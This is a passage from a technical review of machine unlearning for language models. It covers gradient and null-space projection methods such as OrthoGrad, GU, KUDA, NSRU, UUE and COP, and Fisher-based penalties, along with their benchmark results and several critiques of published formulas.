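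One likely reason is that OGD's stored gradients go out of date as the parameters move, while A-GEM recomputes its gradient from stored examples. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the output gradients stay fixed during training. They also found that changes in these gradients matter in practice. Their variant, OGD+, keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each new task. In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) later tested OGD+ and found that it reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 16.1 to 6.0 points on rotated digits, and from 4.2 to 1.1 on shuffled ones. Unlearning methods normally have a retain set and can recompute the gradients at every step, though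 this takes extra computation.

Farajtabar and colleagues also found that large learning rates weakened OGD, as expected of a first-order guarantee.

### OrthoGrad

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, applied subspace projection to unlearning with a small retain set. Their method, OrthoGrad, computes a separate gradient for each example in a retain batch, builds an orthonormal basis from these gradients and projects the forget gradient to be orthogonal to all of them. It then combines the average retain gradient g_r with the projected forget gradient g̃ to give the update direction αg_r + (1 − α)g̃. OrthoGrad trains only low-rank adapters.

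The parameter settings that leave the loss on every retain example unchanged form a curved surface. If the retain gradients are linearly independent, the surface has the dimension of the parameter space minus the number of retain examples. Ideal unlearning would move along this surface, and projection gives a direction tangent to it at the current point. Because the surface is curved, a straight step of finite length leaves it, and OrthoGrad does not move the parameters back. OrthoGrad also protects only the retain examples in the current batch.

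All of OrthoGrad's experiments use speech or image models. In the main ablation, Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recogniser, had to unlearn how to transcribe one speaker. The table gives the mean word error rate over five speakers and the standard deviation across them. The error rate should be high for the forgotten speaker and low for the test set, where the original model scored 11.1.

| Projection | New recordings of forgotten speaker | Test set |
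|---|---|---|
| Against the average | 64.3 ± 35.5 | 29.4 ± 14.1 |
| Against each example | 96.4 ± 7.0 | 26.9 ± 0.6 |
| Against the average, with adapters | 63.3 ± 35.4 | 41.2 ± 25.7 |
| Against each example, with adapters | 81.2 ± 24.0 | 16.4 ± 0.3 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 ± 3.3 | 14.0 ± 0.6 |

Projecting against each example mainly made the results more reliable. Without adapters, the average test error fell by only 2.5 points, but the spread between speakers shrank from 14.1 to 0.6. With adapters, the average error fell by 25 points. The amount of forgetting varied between runs, because training stopped once the error on the forget recordings passed 75 per cent, and the error usually ended well above that threshold.

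The benefit was much smaller on images. Shamsian and colleagues had a ResNet-18 classifier forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, stopping at similar levels of forgetting. Test accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to 70.1 after projection against the average retain gradient and to 71.8 after projection against each example's gradient. With adapters, the figures were 71.4 and 72.0. Adding the retain gradient raised accuracy to 73.3, a larger gain than projecting against each example's gradient had given with adapters.

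On a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, adapters reduced the number of trainable parameters to 884,000 and the computation needed to build the basis by a factor of about 98. OrthoGrad still took 2,657 seconds to forget random ImageNet images, compared with 1,105 for a method that projects against averaged gradients. Zhou and colleagues left OrthoGrad out of their LLM comparison because of the computation that per-example gradients require, so there is no direct evidence that its advantage carries over to language models.

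### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

Zhou and colleagues developed Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), a subspace projection that works with existing LLM unlearning objectives. It uses the fact that a small update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged to first order if and only if the update is orthogonal to the subspace spanned by the gradients of those losses. An orthogonal update has zero inner product with each gradient, so no loss changes to first order. Conversely, if no loss changes to first order, the update is orthogonal to each gradient and therefore to every weighted sum of them.

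Many directions satisfy this condition. For a fixed step length, the projected forget gradient g̃ gives the largest first-order fall in the forget objective.

GU also includes a retain term, which makes a split step:

Δθ = −ρ(g̃ + βg_r)

Here ρ is the step size and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the retain term. Because g̃ is perpendicular to g_r, the retain loss changes by −ρβ|g_r|² to first order, so it stays constant when β is zero and falls otherwise. The forget progress is ρ(|g̃|² + βg_f·g_r), so the retain term reduces forgetting whenever the gradients conflict. Xiao and colleagues use the same order of operations, but with a single direction instead of a subspace.

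Zhou and colleagues bound the second-order drift, assuming that the curvature of the retain loss never exceeds some value C:

ΔL_r ≤ −ρβ|g_r|² + ½Cρ²(|g̃|² + β²|g_r|²)

In the three-parameter example, protecting only the average gives g̃ = (3, 0, 3) and C = 10. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the upper bound on the rise in retain loss is 0.70, while the actual rise is 0.07. The bound guarantees a fall in retain loss only if ρ is below about 0.036. This limit approaches zero as g_r does, so the guarantee is weakest for a model already well trained on its retain data. GU uses the optimiser's learning rate rather than searching for a safe step size, so nothing enforces the limit during training.

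The practical algorithm departs from the theory. Its basis contains gradients averaged over retain batches rather than one gradient per example, so it can still miss conflicts within a batch. It projects gradients only for the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation layers and the output head, so the guarantee doesn't cover any other parameters that are trained.

GU also obtains its retain gradients from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when unlearning begins, so its gradient is zero for every retain example. The invariance condition therefore does not constrain the first step, a problem that OGD avoids by using logit gradients. GU's retain gradients become informative only once the retain outputs have begun to change.

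An optional refinement appears to contain a sign error. It is meant to restore the components of the forget gradient within the protected subspace that help retention. If a and b are the components of the forget and retain gradients along a basis vector, the rule keeps a when ab is negative. But a step of −ρa along that vector changes the retain loss by −ρab, which is then positive, so the published rule keeps the components that raise the retain loss and discards those that lower it. In the three-parameter example, it would restore the −1 in the second entry of the forget gradient, which causes the linear harm. By default, GU limits the restored part to half the length of the projected gradient, which bounds the harm but does not remove it.

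### Why Adam can undo a projection

Adam's rescaling preserves SAGO's sign agreement, but it may not preserve the orthogonality produced by an ordinary projection. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that gradient's square. For example, a projected gradient of (1, −1) is orthogonal to the retain gradient g_r = (1, 1). If Adam multiplies its entries by 1 and 0.1, it becomes (1, −0.1), and its inner product with g_r is 0.9 instead of zero. The retain loss falls in this case, because the parameters move against the gradient, but with a projected gradient of (−1, 1) it would rise by 0.9η.

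To first order, a step Δθ changes the retain loss by g_r·Δθ, whatever the optimiser, so the step actually applied must satisfy g_r·Δθ = 0 to protect the retain loss to that order. Let D be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors, 1/√v. Ignoring momentum, Adam applies the step −ηDg̃, where g̃ is the projected forget gradient, so the requirement becomes g_r·Dg̃ = 0. If g̃ = g_f − c g_r, this holds when c = (g_r·Dg_f)/(g_r·Dg_r). With several protected gradients, the coefficients solve a small system of linear equations.

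Projecting after Adam's rescaling also satisfies the requirement, but it can reverse the forgetting. If g_f = (−1, −5), Adam rescales it to (−1, −0.5), and projecting the result against (1, 1) gives (−0.25, 0.25). Moving against this vector raises the forget objective by η to first order. Subtracting the correct multiple of g_r before rescaling cannot have this effect.

GU is meant to account for Adam through a metric H, a matrix of weights that redefines which vectors count as perpendicular. It rescales the gradients by the square root of H, projects them in the ordinary way, reverses the rescaling and passes the result to Adam. Zhou and colleagues define H inconsistently, as 1/v in their description of the algorithm and as 1/√v in their ablation. Only 1/√v makes the applied step perpendicular to g_r. The table shows the difference for g_f = (−2, 0), with the same retain gradient and scaling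 factors as before.

| Projection before Adam | Gradient after rescaling | Inner product with g_r |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Ordinary | (−1, 0.1) | −0.9 |
| GU with H = 1/√v | (−0.18, 0.18) | 0 |
| GU with H = 1/v | (−0.02, 0.20) | 0.18 |

With H = 1/v, the correction goes too far. The resulting step is off perpendicular by the same angle as the step from ordinary projection, but in the opposite direction.

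A related problem is that GU's formal invariance condition is g_rᵀHΔθ = 0, which a remark in the proof treats as equivalent to the correct condition, g_rᵀΔθ = 0. The two generally differ. If g_r = (1, 1) and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, the condition with H allows the direction (1, −10), while the correct one allows (1, −1). The later derivations multiply the gradients by the inverse of H, which cancels H and gives the right change in loss.

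ONG, a continual-learning method from Yadav and colleagues, rescales both the new gradient and the stored ones by an approximate inverse of the Fisher information matrix, then projects the new gradient in the ordinary way. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. On shuffled digits, average forgetting of earlier tasks was 58.7 points with ONG, compared with 4.2 with OGD. Yadav and colleagues did not establish the cause, but ONG's step is perpendicular to the rescaled old gradients instead of the original ones, which is the same error that H = 1/v produces.

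GU's geometry ablation shows a small benefit from Adam's scaling. For SimNPO with GU on Llama-3.2-3B, replacing ordinary geometry with H = 1/√v lowered forget extraction strength from 0.21 to 0.17 and raised retain extraction strength from 0.76 to 0.78. On the 1B model, forget extraction strength fell from 0.26 to 0.21, but GU's main result for that model on the 1 per cent forget set is 0.12. The unexplained gap between 0.21 and 0.12 is larger than the effect of the geometry. The ablation did not measure the inner product between the applied step and g_r, which would have tested the condition directly.

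Even with the correct metric, the protection is not exact. Adam's momentum mixes in earlier gradients, which were perpendicular to earlier retain gradients but may not be perpendicular to the current ones. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and GU does not project this change. An exact method would have to include both effects before checking the inner product.

### What GU changes in practice

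Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning objectives on TOFU, using three Llama models and three forget-set sizes. Retain extraction strength improved in 66 of the 72 combinations and model utility in 62. Forget extraction strength improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and worsened in 21. In 29 combinations, no measure, including one of privacy, got worse.

The table gives scores with and without GU for six of the objectives, after Llama-3.2-1B unlearned 10 per cent of the authors. CEU trains the model towards altered cross-entropy targets, UNDIAL trains it to match a version of its own outputs in which the forget answers are less likely, and WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

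| Objective | Forget extraction strength | Retain extraction strength | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.706 | 0.648 | 0.599 |
| Gradient difference | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.120 → 0.153 | 0.476 → 0.480 |
| CEU | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.035 → 0.437 | 0.000 → 0.584 |
| DPO | 0.183 → 0.182 | 0.263 → 0.279 | 0.216 → 0.301 |
| SimNPO | 0.184 → 0.110 | 0.464 → 0.535 | 0.578 → 0.588 |
| UNDIAL | 0.046 → 0.040 | 0.263 → 0.689 | 0.564 → 0.602 |
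| WGA | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.447 → 0.483 | 0.582 → 0.586 |

CEU improves most clearly, from a collapsed model to one with nearly its original utility and no loss of forgetting. Gradient difference gains much less and still loses about three-quarters of its retain extraction strength. UNDIAL with GU scores higher on retain data than the original model. Holding the retain loss constant could not produce this gain, so it must come at least partly from further training on the retain set.

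SimNPO's stronger forgetting is harder to explain, because projection can only reduce a step's first-order progress on forgetting at a given learning rate. Adam's rescaling is unlikely to be the main reason, because GU had a similar effect with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale parameters separately. In a separate test on the 3B model, GU lowered SimNPO's forget extraction strength from 0.39 to 0.17 with AdamW and from 0.42 to 0.20 with stochastic gradient descent. The effect probably builds up over many steps, as the projected run follows a different path.

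GU can also make results worse. With NPO on the 3B model and the 5 per cent forget set, it improved only the privacy score. Model utility fell from 0.483 to 0.433, retain extraction strength fell from 0.145 to 0.133, and forget extraction strength rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.063.

On WMDP's computer-security questions, some of the ability that GU retained came with weaker forgetting. The original model scored 0.445 on the hazardous questions and 0.585 on MMLU. WGA alone reduced both scores to about 0.25, the level expected from guessing. Adding GU raised MMLU from 0.255 to 0.550, but it also raised hazardous accuracy from 0.246 to 0.382. The model kept most of its general ability but lost only about a third of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions. Adding GU to gradient difference worked better, since MMLU rose from 0.477 to 0.494 and hazardous accuracy fell from 0.242 to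 0.238. Adding it to CEU changed neither score.

Results on MUSE were similarly mixed. On the Harry Potter novels, adding GU to SimNPO raised word overlap with the correct answers on retained questions from 0.51 to 0.60 and lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.141 to 0.081. Gradient difference and CEU both scored zero on the retained questions, with or without GU. On the news articles, GU raised CEU's score on retained questions from zero to 0.43. The experiments do not show whether the failures on the novels came from curvature or from poor estimates of the retain gradients.

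On Llama-3.2-1B, GU added between 1.3 and about 3 per cent to training time and less than 5 per cent to peak memory, even with up to 32 directions per parameter tensor. With one direction, peak memory grew by only 38 MB. A single direction covering a billion parameters would need 2 GB, so the low overhead seems to depend on protecting only a small part of the network.

The same test gives little evidence that the extra directions helped. Forget extraction strength was 0.12 with 1, 8 or 32 directions, and model utility was 0.59 with one direction and 0.60 with 8 or 32. Retain extraction strength would have been the more sensitive measure, but Zhou and colleagues did not report it for this comparison. Since GU's directions come from batch averages, the comparison also does not show whether per-example gradients would protect an LLM better.

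## Projecting against layer inputs, and protecting earlier deletions

Most of an LLM's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give the output h = Wx. This allows a different form of gradient projection, which protects each layer's inputs on retained text instead of the gradients from that text.

Let δ, often called the output error, be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights is δxᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. The layer's gradient G over a batch is the average of these products.

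An update ΔW changes the layer's output for x by ΔW x. If ΔW x = 0, the output stays the same, however large the update is. To meet this condition for a set of protected inputs, let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span, and replace the gradient with

G̃ = G(I − VVᵀ)

This removes the protected directions from every row of G, so G̃x = 0 for every protected x.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. A retain example produces the input x_r = (1, 0, 0), and a forget example produces the input x_f = (1, 1, 0) with output error (2, −1). The forget gradient has rows (2, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, the plain step changes the output by (−0.4, 0.2) for the forget input and by (−0.2, 0.1) for the retain input. Projecting the gradient against x_r leaves the rows (0, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The projected step keeps the retain output the same and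 changes the forget output by (−0.2, 0.1), half as much as under the plain step.

### A stronger condition than gradient orthogonality

To first order, this layer contributes δ_rᵀΔW x_r to the change in retain loss, where δ_r is the output error on the retain example. Gradient projection sets this number to zero, while input projection sets the whole vector ΔW x_r to zero. If δ_r is (1, 2) in the example, the retain gradient has rows (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its inner product with the forget gradient is zero. Gradient projection therefore leaves the plain step unchanged, even though it changes the retain output by (−0.2, 0.1).

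Belieni and colleagues point out that the input condition holds for every example rather than on average, and for every differentiable loss. It also avoids the problem of vanishing retain gradients, because x_r does not shrink when δ_r does. If the condition holds at every layer, the network's output on the example does not change, which removes both the linear and curvature terms.

The stronger condition rules out more updates, because protecting one input removes as many directions from the space of possible weight changes as the layer has outputs, while protecting one gradient removes only one.

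Forgetting is also less effective when forget and retain inputs overlap. For a single forget input x_f, the projected step keeps a share of the first-order progress equal to the share of x_f's squared length that lies outside the protected subspace. This share is half in the example, and zero if x_f lies entirely inside the subspace. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* notes that in the latter case no permitted update can change the layer's response to x_f. Some overlap is almost inevitable, because texts on different subjects share grammar and format. For instance, TOFU's questions about forgotten authors have the same form as its questions about retained ones.

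### Estimating the protected subspace

The technique comes from the continual-learning method Gradient Projection Memory, which stores a compact basis of each layer's inputs from earlier tasks. Two methods from 2024, PGU and UNSC, adapted the idea to unlearning in image classifiers, using retained data in place of earlier tasks. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the retain examples through the model and record the inputs to each chosen layer.
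2. Stack these inputs as the columns of a matrix.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs' total squared length, or energy, lies along each.
4. Protect the strongest directions and allow updates along the rest, which form an approximate null space.

A cut-off is necessary because a large sample of text usually has at least a small component along every direction, which leaves no exact null space. Suppose the layer in the example also receives a weak retain input, (0, 0.1, 0). The direction of the first retain input holds 99 per cent of the energy, so a rule that protects 90 per cent of the energy protects only that direction. The projected step then changes the output for the weak input by (−0.02, 0.01), a tenth of the change for the forget input. Protecting both directions would prevent this, but the forget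 input (1, 1, 0) would then lie inside the protected subspace and the layer could not forget it.

### KUDA

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a relaxed null space with a loss that turns the model's internal representation of forget text away from its original direction. It updates only the last matrix of the feed-forward block in a few consecutive layers, usually four. It selects these layers by causal tracing, which corrupts the model's input and then restores one internal activation at a time to find which ones recover the correct answer.

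KUDA builds its projector from the average of xxᵀ over the retain inputs. It permits updates along the directions whose singular values in this matrix fall below a threshold τ. A lower τ protects more directions, which improves retention but weakens forgetting. To choose τ, Fang and colleagues set the forget loss to an aggressive strength and lowered τ until their combined forgetting score fell below 0.9. On WMDP this happened at 0.001, so they chose 0.002 and then tuned the strength of the forget loss.

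KUDA reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.8 to 29.9 per cent, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. MMLU accuracy fell further on newer models, from 63.3 to 60.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.0 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B. On MUSE's news articles, knowledge memorisation fell from 55.0 to 53.1 on the retain set and to 0.3 on the forget set. A retrained model scored 33.3 on the forget set, so KUDA removed more than retraining would.

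An ablation suggests that the benefit of projection depends on the forget loss. Fang and colleagues replaced the projection with a weight on the retain loss, and also swapped their own forget loss for the one used in RMU, which pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector. Li and colleagues introduced RMU with WMDP. Each cell below gives the score on forgotten knowledge, where lower is better, followed by the score on retained knowledge. For WMDP, the retain set was harmless text close in subject to the hazardous material.

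| Benchmark and loss | Weighted retain loss | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, KUDA's loss | 28.6 / 52.5 | 27.4 / 55.5 |
| WMDP, RMU's loss | 28.2 / 51.9 | 27.5 / 51.2 |
| MUSE novels, KUDA's loss | 31.7 / 56.0 | 32.5 / 63.1 |
| MUSE novels, RMU's loss | 30.9 / 58.4 | 34.6 / 53.6 |

With KUDA's loss, projection improved retention by 3 points on WMDP and by 7 on the novels. With RMU's loss, it made little difference on WMDP and worsened both scores on the novels. Fang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that KUDA's loss treats forget and retain data differently, but the ablation does not isolate that feature.

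### Null-space constrained LoRA

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the projection into a low-rank adapter. Its method, NSRU, replaces the adapter's usual product of two thin matrices, BA, with BA(I − VVᵀ), up to a scaling factor. The constraint then holds for any A and B, so Adam's rescaling cannot undo it.

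NSRU protects only a small part of the input space. It records one vector per retain example, taken at the last token of the prompt on TOFU and at the last token of the whole text on WMDP. From the 128 strongest directions in these vectors, it keeps the fewest that hold 90 per cent of their combined energy. The models have 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so NSRU protects at most about 3 per cent of the directions, and inputs at other token positions may fall outside the protected subspace.

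The training objective lowers the probability of the original answer, teaches the model a prepared safe reply, and includes a retain loss. After Llama-3.1-8B unlearned 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, forget extraction strength was zero and model utility was 0.686, up from 0.626 before unlearning. Utility was 0.612 without the projection, and zero with the projection but no retain loss. The projection therefore improved retention but could not by itself prevent collapse, perhaps because it covered so few directions.

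Forget quality was about 10⁻⁶, so the model's truth ratios still differed clearly from the reference model's. NPO's forget quality was 0.088, but its utility was only 0.096.

### Orthogonal null-space adapters

UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward block in several middle layers. Each matrix starts as the identity, which has no effect, and removing it later restores the original model. For every forget token, UUE finds a small change to the layer's output that would make the original answer more likely. It then moves the output towards the opposite of the resulting vector. Once these targets are known, a single matrix formula gives the best projected update, with no further training steps.

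UUE permits updates only along directions where the sum of hhᵀ over all retain tokens has an eigenvalue below γ = 0.01. Here h is the feed-forward output, which is the input to the new matrix. The total change across the retain representations is therefore at most √γ, or 0.1, times the size of the update. UUE sums over tokens, whereas KUDA averages, so adding retain text raises UUE's eigenvalues and leaves fewer directions for forgetting. A threshold tuned on one retain set may therefore be too strict for a larger one.

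On TOFU's 1 per cent forget set, UUE reduced the overlap between Phi-1.5B's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.95 to 0.32, below the retrained model's 0.44. Utility hardly changed, from 0.521 to 0.520. Lowering γ to 0.001 weakened forgetting slightly, to an overlap of 0.33. Raising it to 0.1 reduced utility to 0.504 with almost no gain in forgetting. Removing the projection lowered both utility and forget quality.

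Utility fell more on Llama-2-7B with the 5 per cent set, from 0.634 to 0.579. On Yi-34B, the largest model tested, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 75.3 to 45.2 per cent, still well above chance, while the MMLU score fell from 72.6 to 71.0.

All three null-space methods have results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP. The last column gives RMU's biology and MMLU scores from the same experiments.

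| Method | Cut-off | Biology questions | MMLU | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUDA | Average energy below 0.002 | 63.8 → 29.9 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 29.2 / 56.9 |
| NSRU | 90 per cent of leading energy protected | 63.6 → 27.3 | 57.7 → 56.5 | 24.7 / 23.0 |
| UUE | Total energy below 0.01 | 64.5 → 37.0 | 60.8 → 48.7 | 40.9 / 42.4 |

RMU's MMLU score ranges from 23.0 to 56.9 on the same model, so its settings must have differed greatly. KUDA's lead over RMU is tiny, while NSRU's is large mainly because RMU collapsed in that comparison. The table therefore isn't enough to tell which null-space method is best.

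### Sequential deletion requests

Deletion requests usually arrive over time, and each new round of unlearning changes weights that earlier rounds already changed. This can bring back forgotten content, or push the earlier forgetting further than intended and damage utility. Belieni and colleagues therefore require later updates to keep each earlier forget objective from rising or falling far from the value it had reached. An update orthogonal to the gradient of an earlier objective leaves that objective unchanged to first order.

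The most direct approach is to store the old gradients. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* introduces ONPO, a preference-based unlearning method that caches gradients from earlier requests and projects each new update orthogonal to the subspace they span. On a sequence of TOFU requests, ONPO achieved a better trade-off between forget quality and model utility than gradient ascent or NPO. As with OGD, however, the cached gradients go out of date, and recomputing them would require the deleted data.

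*FG-OrIU* (Feng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) works with layer inputs instead, in image classifiers that must forget one group of classes after another. It uses SVD to find a forgetting subspace and a remaining subspace at each layer. After each request, the forgetting subspace expands and the remaining one contracts. Updates are meant to stay inside the forgetting subspace and outside the remaining one, but the published formula does not do this exactly. When the two subspaces are perpendicular, it subtracts the gradient's component in the remaining subspace twice, which reverses that component instead of removing it. Applying the two projections one after the other would avoid the error.

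### Continual Orthogonal Projection

Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), by Belieni and colleagues, applies input projection to sequential requests in LLMs. It protects the inputs produced by earlier forget sets, not those of the retain set. Each linear layer has a basis V, which starts empty. For each request, COP proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the gradient G of the forget objective plus the retain loss.
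2. Replace it with G(I − VVᵀ), update the weights, and repeat both steps until training ends.
3. Run the forget set through the updated model and record the inputs to each layer.
4. Remove the components of these inputs that V already covers.
5. Apply SVD to the remainder and keep the fewest directions that hold a share τ of its energy, up to a limit r_max.
6. Add these directions to V, restore orthonormality and move on to the next request.

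COP projects the retain gradient as well as the forget gradient, because training on retained text could otherwise restore deleted content. Later rounds need only the basis, so the operator can discard the old forget sets. The basis also takes up fairly little memory. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, storing 1,024 protected directions takes half as much memory as storing one gradient.

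Belieni and colleagues prove that later requests leave the model's output on an earlier forget example exactly unchanged if three conditions hold.

- Every trainable parameter is a weight in a projected linear layer, which means freezing embeddings, biases and normalisation parameters.
- The projection applies to the final weight change, after any rescaling by the optimiser.
- Every layer input that the example produced at the end of its own request lies in the protected subspace.

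The proof follows the example through the network. The first linear layer receives the same input as before, and its weight change has no effect on that input, so its output is the same. Operations without trainable parameters, such as the attention calculation, return the same result from the same inputs. The next linear layer therefore receives its old input too, and the argument repeats up to the final output. The proof uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds for steps of any size. The same reasoning would apply to retain examples if a method protected all of their inputs.

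The experiments do not fully meet any of these conditions. Embeddings and normalisation parameters are trained without projecting their gradients, and AdamW rescales the projected gradients. SVD discards some input directions, and paraphrases of the forgotten text may produce inputs outside the subspace. The protection is therefore approximate, and errors can build up over later requests.

### The capacity limit

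The basis V never shrinks. If a layer's inputs have d dimensions and V holds r directions, later updates can act on only the remaining d − r directions. After k requests, r can be as large as k times r_max, and the layer can no longer change once r reaches d. Even before then, a new request will have no effect on the layer if the inputs that the request's data produces there already lie within the protected subspace.

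The main experiments allowed up to 256 new directions per request. Llama-3.2-1B has hidden states with 2,048 entries, so eight requests that each used all 256 would freeze every layer that takes these states directly as input. A lower r_max or τ delays this freezing but leaves more of each earlier deletion unprotected.

### Results after five requests

Belieni and colleagues split TOFU's 5 per cent forget set into five requests of two authors each. The table shows scores after the last request, without and with COP. Every objective includes a retain loss, so gradient ascent here is the same as gradient difference. Extraction strength is computed over all the forget examples.

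| Objective | 1B utility | 1B extraction strength | 3B utility | 3B extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.599 | 0.73 | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 → 0.461 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.224 → 0.566 | 0.03 → 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.496 → 0.532 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.456 → 0.571 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 → 0.517 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.554 → 0.600 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Refusal training | 0.037 → 0.465 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.056 → 0.477 | 0.07 → 0.11 |

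COP preserved more utility in every row, most of all for gradient ascent and refusal training, which nearly eliminated the model's utility without it. Part of the gain for gradient ascent may come from weaker forgetting, since the 3B model still predicted 71% of answer tokens correctly with COP, compared with 12% without. The SimNPO results are cleaner evidence, because COP raised utility by about 0.05 on both models while forgetting barely changed.

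Belieni and colleagues chose the best settings for each version independently, which also affects the comparison. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so with identical settings the versions with and without it should give the same result after that request. The results are close for gradient ascent and SimNPO, but not for NPO, where the 3B model's utility after one request was 0.614 with COP and 0.658 without. The separate tuning must account for this gap, so the later differences for NPO combine the effects of projection and tuning.

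Two methods designed for sequential requests did worse on the 1B model. O³, which stores its deletions in an adapter that a detector switches on for relevant questions, had a utility of 0.576 but an extraction strength of 0.36. ALKN, which applies each request to different parameters, removed the targeted knowledge thoroughly but ended with a utility of 0.004.

On RWKU, a 3B model had to forget 20 real people in five requests. COP raised final utility from 0.366 to 0.485 for gradient ascent and from 0.620 to 0.720 for SimNPO, but only from 0.603 to 0.605 for NPO. Many of these scores exceed the original model's 0.497 because the utility measure includes questions about people who also appear in the retain set.

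The results give less evidence about whether earlier deletions last, because the forgetting scores pool all requests so far and do not track the first deletion separately. Even without COP, extraction strength on the 1B model fell between the first request and the fifth for every objective. Forgotten content does not seem to have returned in these runs, and COP mainly helped by preventing excessive forgetting.

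It is also unclear whether protecting these particular directions matters. On the 1B model, utility rose as r_max increased from 16 to 64 to 256, while extraction strength stayed nearly constant. COP should produce this result if the directions used by earlier forget sets are the right ones to protect, but removing any other directions might also preserve utility by shrinking the space of updates. Belieni and colleagues report no control with a random subspace of the same size, which could separate the two explanations.

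All the results come from a single random seed, five requests and models with at most three billion parameters. The forgetting scores use the same questions that the models trained on, and the experiments include no relearning or extraction attacks. The theorem would not cover relearning either, because someone who fine-tunes the model later need not apply the projection.

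## Fisher information and the penalty on parameter change

Gradient projection blocks movement in some directions, whereas a Fisher penalty allows movement in every direction but is larger for changes to parameters along which the retain loss curves steeply. The penalty uses the Fisher information, an estimate of this curvature, in place of the Hessian H.

### Definition

To measure how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to its parameters, take an input x, draw an output y from the model's own distribution p(y|x), and let s be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the parameters. The Fisher information matrix is the average of ssᵀ over inputs and sampled outputs:

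F = E[ssᵀ]

The diagonal entry F_i of the Fisher information matrix is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to parameter i. If changing parameter i does not affect any output probability, F_i is zero.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and chooses between a correct token and one alternative, giving the correct token probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for the correct token and −p for the alternative. Averaging the squares of these derivatives, weighted by each token's probability, gives the Fisher information, F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). F is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0.0099 when p is 0.99.

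### Why it approximates curvature

Differentiating log p twice gives ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. When y is sampled from the model, the average of ∇²p/p is the sum of ∇²p over all outputs, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The average Hessian of −log p therefore equals F.

The retain loss uses real text instead of samples from the model, so its Hessian H can differ from F. The two agree if the model's probabilities match the distribution of the real text. F also approaches H as a model trained with the usual classification loss fits its data more closely, because H equals F plus a term that shrinks with the model's prediction errors (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

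F also never has negative curvature, whereas the Hessian of an LLM commonly does, so a penalty built from F cannot reward movement away from the original model. The penalty ½ΔθᵀFΔθ approximates the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the changed model's, regardless of how well the model fits the data. It can therefore be used to estimate how far the model's behaviour on retain inputs has shifted.

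### Elastic weight consolidation

For a model that already fits its retain data well, dropping the small linear term from the expansion of the retain loss and replacing H with the diagonal of F leaves

ΔL_r ≈ ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ⁰ is the original model. Multiplying this by a weight λ gives the penalty (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)², which training adds to its main objective.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the penalty for continual learning as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and derived it from Bayes' rule. After a network has learned task A, the posterior distribution p(θ|A) contains all the information that the task's data provides about the parameters. The posterior after both tasks is proportional to p(B|θ) p(θ|A), so the network can learn task B without the old data if it has a good approximation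 of p(θ|A). EWC uses a Gaussian centred on the old parameters, with the diagonal of F as the inverse variances. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian is the penalty, up to a constant.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, where each new shuffle was a new task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty with equal weight on every parameter preserved the first task better but constrained the network too much to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

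### The penalty in unlearning

For unlearning, the objective becomes L_f(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)², with F measured on the retain set. The original model learned the forget set too, so Fisher scores from that set would protect the parameters that store the unwanted content.

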